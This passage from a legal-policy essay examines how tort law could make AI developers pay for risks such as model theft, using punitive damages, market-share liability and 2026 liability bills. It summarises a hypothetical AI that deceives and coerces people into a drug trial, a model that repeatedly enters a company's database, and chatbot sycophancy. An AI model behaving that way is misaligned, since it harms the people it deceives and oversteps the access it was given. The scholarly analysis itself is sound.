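Finally, the searches must go beyond the network's ordinary precautions. With the invented figures they do, because they weren't worth their $1.2 million cost before the theft, when they would have cut the expected loss by only $1 million, from $2 million. After the theft, they cut it by $2.5 million. In practice, ordinary precautions are harder to identify. Federal rules already require hospitals to assess the risks to their patients' records, and as publicly available models get better at hacking, the network might have needed weekly searches within a year anyway. In that case the developer should pay only for the searches made before then.

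### Purely financial loss

The claim fails because of the kind of loss involved. Monitoring awards pay for a person's medical care, and nearly every state that allows them has done so only for toxic exposure. The hospital network is an organization whose computers still work, so its loss is purely financial.

Negligence law generally compensates people for financial losses that follow from an injury to their body or property, but not for purely financial losses. In October 2015, a gas storage well near Los Angeles began a leak that lasted about four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost their customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover their losses, partly because it saw no workable way to decide which of them were close enough to the leak. Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief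 judge, gave the classic reason for the rule in 1931, when he warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

A stolen model fits that description well. Any hospital, bank or water company could order extra searches and send the developer the bill. If 5,000 organisations each spent $1.2 million, the total would be $6 billion, even though no one had been attacked.

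The network's best answer is that it spent the money to prevent physical harm. Under section 919 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, a person whose legally protected interests a tort has endangered can recover what she reasonably spends to avert the harm. Patients' lives and working computers are such interests. But carelessness is not usually a tort until it hurts someone, so the argument assumes what the network has to prove. Justice Ginsburg avoided this circularity in *Buckley* by treating the cost of the tests as the injury. A court that agreed with her could treat the hospitals' spending as an injury too, but she was writing about a worker who had breathed the dust.

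In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, imagines a similar case in which a model malfunctions and repeatedly enters a company's database. The model damages nothing, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently offers no redress, citing the *Hamidi* decision about unwanted e-mails at Intel. A judge who wanted to help would have to invent a new duty of care, modelled on the federal statute against computer crime. Even the company in his example has a stronger case than the hospital network, because the model has actually entered its systems.

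### A price for the risk itself

The network could seek compensation for the added risk instead of for the searches. Under the lost-chance formula, a three-percentage-point increase in the risk of a $100 million loss would give it a claim for $3 million.

That figure leaves out the effect of the network's searches, which reduce the expected loss to $2.5 million, only $500,000 more than before the theft. The theft therefore cost the network $1.7 million, counting the $500,000 increase in expected loss and the $1.2 million spent on searches. If a court awarded $3 million for the risk and $1.2 million for the searches, the network would receive about two and a half times what the theft cost it.

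Proportional damages would be more useful after an attack. Suppose criminals shut down an intensive-care unit and a patient dies. If the theft had raised the risk of such an attack from 2% to 5%, the probability that it caused the attack is (5 − 2)/5, or 60%, and the family can meet the ordinary standard of proof. If the theft had raised the risk only to 3%, the probability is one third. The family would lose under the all-or-nothing rule but recover a third of its damages under a proportional one. However, courts have mostly limited proportional damages to medical cases.

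The same arithmetic produces enormous sums when applied to a whole country. Suppose that AI developers raise each American's chance of dying in the coming year by 0.2 percentage points, and that a life is worth $13 million. Both numbers are illustrative, though US regulators value a life at about that much. Each person's claim is 0.002 × $13 million, or $26,000. For 340 million people, the total is about $8.8 trillion, more than a quarter of annual US GDP.

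The arithmetic is easy, so difficulty in calculating damages is not a good reason to refuse them. But the result is only as reliable as the estimate of risk. If the true increase in risk were a thousandth as large, each person would be owed $26 and the total would be $8.8 billion. The result also depends on the value placed on a life. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that tort awards for death tend to be lower than regulators' figures, largely because they leave out the value of the person's life to her. The jury in *Matsuyama* put the loss at $875,000. At that value and the original estimate of risk, the claim falls to $1,750 a person and $595 billion in total.

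A judge who believed the original figures would also have little reason to award damages. An added risk of 0.2 percentage points means 680,000 expected deaths in a year. No court would let a company pay for those in advance and carry on, even if it had the money, so the calculation supports an injunction instead. In federal court, *TransUnion* would in any case bar a damages claim based only on a risk that has not materialised.

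### When several developers add to one risk

The national example depended on knowing how much of the danger came from each developer. When that is unknown, the nearest model is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed a tumour as an adult. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills.

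In *Sindell*, the California Supreme Court allowed the plaintiff to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay a portion of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills she took. Ramakrishnan cites the case as the best-known example of how courts often relax the proof of causation when the usual rules would shut out a whole class of people with good claims.

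Suppose criminals steal similar models from three developers and use one to help attack a hospital, but nobody can tell which one. If the developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, a court following *Sindell* would divide a $10 million judgment into $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. Market share was a tolerable measure of the danger each DES company created because the companies used the same formula, so a firm that sold twice as many pills created about twice the danger. But the developer with half the AI market may have the safest model. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), New York's highest court refused to divide liability among gun makers by market share, partly because guns are not identical and the companies had marketed them differently.

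A court could try to measure each developer's contribution to the risk directly. New York's highest court moved in that direction in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), another DES case. It treated a company's share of the national market as a measure of the danger the company had created for the public, and made companies pay even if they could prove they had not made the plaintiff's pills. For AI, measuring risk directly would require testing how much each model helps an attacker.

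Even good tests might not settle each developer's share, because the risks from the models may overlap. Suppose any one of the three stolen models would raise the chance of an attack from 2% to 5%, and adding the other two would not raise it further. Each developer could then truthfully say that the theft of its own model made no difference. A court would have to split the three percentage points by some rule of fairness, such as one point each.

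*Sindell* and *Hymowitz* both concerned women who were already ill. The two decisions help plaintiffs who do not know whom to sue, a problem the hospital network does not have.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a way to make developers pay for a catastrophe that may never happen. Because no one can collect damages after the worst disasters, Weil would wait for a smaller harm that a court can compensate, then add punitive damages for the larger harm that the same conduct risked.

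Weil's example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some fall ill and sue. The system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues its task in ways its developers did not intend. The developers could not have been confident in advance that its failure would be so limited. Weil would make them pay for the risk that it would fail catastrophically.

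Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, which he calls uninsurable risk. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. The first fraction is therefore the plaintiff's share of that compensable harm.

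The second fraction measures how closely her injury is related to the disaster. If precautions that halved the expected harm to her would also halve the uninsurable risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average for all compensable harms. The most money therefore goes to cases in which preventing the small harm would also help prevent the large one.

In the podcast, Weil imagines a system that might cause either of two disasters. The probability that it kills a million people is 0.01%, and the probability that it wipes out humanity is 0.0001%, or one in a million. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. The second has an expected cost of $80 billion, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. *N* is therefore $81 billion, nearly all of it from the less likely disaster.

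Suppose one of the deceived patients has $2 million in ordinary damages, out of a total of $200 million for everyone the system hurts. Her share is 1%. If *E*ₚ is 0.2 and *E*ₐ is 0.4, the second fraction is one half, and her punitive damages are $81 billion × 0.01 × 0.5, or $405 million. If all the other victims also sued and won, the punitive awards would total $81 billion.

That total is right only if a smaller harm was certain to come first. Suppose there was a 10% chance of $200 million in compensable harm and a 90% chance of none. A developer that pays $81 billion one time in ten expects to pay $8.1 billion, a tenth of the risk it created. The formula corrects for this if *C*ₜ is the harm expected in advance, because using $20 million rather than $200 million makes every award ten times larger. Weil defines *C*ₜ as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system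 has actually done, which would remove the correction.

With the correction, the awards total $810 billion. Weil says insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion, so developers might be unable to insure against awards meant to charge them for uninsurable risks. He acknowledges part of the problem in a post for LawAI, a research institute, writing that liability works poorly for these risks if small warning incidents are unlikely. The proposal is therefore least effective against a system that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe.

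### Limits on punitive awards

Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement. A legislature could do so, but it could not remove the constitutional due process limits that the U.S. Supreme Court has placed on punitive damages.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court struck down a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in ordinary damages. It said few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The patient with $2 million in damages could therefore expect at most about $18 million, or 4% of what Weil's formula gives her.

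An earlier case helps him more. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on ordinary damages of only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost the victim millions if it had worked. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm that counts is harm the defendant might have done to the plaintiff. A jury may treat conduct as more blameworthy because it endangered others, but may not punish the defendant directly for what happened to them.

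That distinction removes almost all of *N*. The patient's own share of a one-in-a-million extinction risk is $10, one millionth of $10 million. The other $80 billion is for the risk to strangers, most of whom will never sue. Weil could argue that *Williams* concerned smokers whom the company had allegedly already injured, and that an extinction risk is not the subject of anyone else's lawsuit. The Court's wording mostly rules out that argument.

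Compulsory insurance would avoid the problem, because a premium does not punish anyone. Weil's paper considers requiring developers to insure against liability before they train or deploy advanced systems. A developer would then pay before anyone was hurt, and would pay more if the insurer thought its model was dangerous. But the money would go to the insurer, and the hospital network would still have to pay for its own searches. The premium would also reflect only the losses the policy covers, and at $10 million a life, a $10 billion policy covers 1,000 deaths.

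### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan worries most that liability gives developers a reason not to look for danger. If a company tests its model and finds a risk, the records may help future plaintiffs prove that the model caused their injuries. They also show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive. Ramakrishnan thinks it is more serious in AI because regulators force many other companies to test their products, and because the companies that build frontier models know the most about them.

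Weil's proposal would give developers a stronger reason not to write down their risk estimates. In the example above, an internal memo that increased the estimated chance of extinction from one in 10 million to one in a million would add $72 billion to *N*, so few company lawyers would encourage anyone to write it.

Weil would base *N* on what a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had or should have had, so a company could not reduce what it owes by refusing to investigate. But a jury would still need evidence of what a proper investigation would have found. Weil proposes using model evaluations, which would estimate whether a system could cause a particular kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. Outside experts could run some of these tests after an incident, but they would usually need the developer's cooperation, and the developer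 would be better off if it had kept fewer records.

Careful testing can also help a defendant by showing a jury that the company took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan accepts this but doubts it is enough. He suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that loses a lawsuit and had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, officers and directors who had not arranged outside checks could be personally liable. These changes would increase liability for failing to investigate, but each applies only after the developer has injured someone. Partly for that reason, he concludes that government or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work before any harm occurs.

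Weil and Ramakrishnan have disagreed about this for some time. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors had earlier described tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation is in place. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. If developers hold most of the knowledge, as both men believe, Weil is right that they need a financial reason to use it, though Ramakrishnan has the better argument about whether they would share it.

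### Dean Ball on courts

The policy writer Dean Ball has different doubts about tort law. His essay *For All Issues So Triable*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, discusses the suit Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI in 2025. Raine died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Ball writes that people can abuse the tort system by suing over frivolous harms, or harms a company could not reasonably have reduced, and that an unrestrained system "really could squash the American AI industry". He wants legislation to guide judges.

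Yet Ball also defends courts. He thinks the Raine suit shows the system working as designed, because it concerned a danger legislators had missed. That danger was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and neither the European Union's AI Act nor the American bills he lists mentioned it. He expects lawmakers to keep guessing wrong about which dangers matter, and he values lawsuits because they deal "entirely with actual, realized harms".

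That defence does not cover a suit over risk alone, where a judge would have to make the same sort of guess as a legislator. The need to guess is also a problem for Weil's formula, since nearly all of the money in the example depends on a disaster that did not happen.

Weil answers that the government doesn't need to know how to make AI safe to hold companies liable, because liability leaves them to work that out and makes them pay if they fail. He also thinks juries can be inaccurate without doing much damage if their awards aren't consistently too high or too low, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average. That is reasonable for injuries that come up in thousands of cases. It is less reassuring when one verdict could be $81 billion or $81 million depending on which expert the jury believes, because the larger verdict could bankrupt a company before lower awards in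 other cases offset it.

### The liability bills of 2026

Several 2026 proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for legislatures in July. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect (Future of Life Institute, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). The harm must include at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months.

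The bill would let victims sue individually or as a class, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. If several developers had contributed to the same model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them, and the developers would then split the bill among themselves. That is more generous to victims than *Sindell*, but it covers only companies in one chain of development, so it would not apply to the three developers in the earlier example, who had built separate models.

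The Institute's bill still requires a great deal of harm. An attack that disabled the hospital network might count as disruption of critical infrastructure even if nobody died. If the weekly searches prevented the attack, it would not count, and the network would again have to pay for the searches itself.

Strict liability is also a poor deterrent against disasters that a company cannot pay for. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion in harm, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

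| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is clearly best for the public. Under strict liability, though, the developer chooses the basic one, because its cost plus the expected payment comes to $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better because a careful developer can avoid liability altogether. If a court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer pays only that programme's $50 million cost and chooses it. But if the court requires the comprehensive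 programme, a developer that cares only about money will still choose the basic one, because $60 million is less than $200 million. On his own figures, negligence is better than strict liability but does not lead the developer to choose the comprehensive programme.

Supporters of strict liability reply that a developer is liable for negligence only if it skipped a reasonable precaution, and that for some failures nobody knows of any such precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He quotes Lord Reid, who said in a 1951 case about a stray cricket ball that people should not play on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

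In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft, apparently the same one, as helping "those harmed" by AI systems to claim damages. By that description, the draft also requires harm before someone can claim damages.

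The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, may go slightly further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could cover Ramakrishnan's company, whose database a model entered without damaging anything, if the final text does not also require a loss. But a model would still need to have acted against the plaintiff, so the hospital network could not sue under this provision while it only feared an attack. It could ask the Commerce Secretary to act, because the draft addresses earlier dangers by placing federal evaluators inside AI companies and letting the Secretary block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous.
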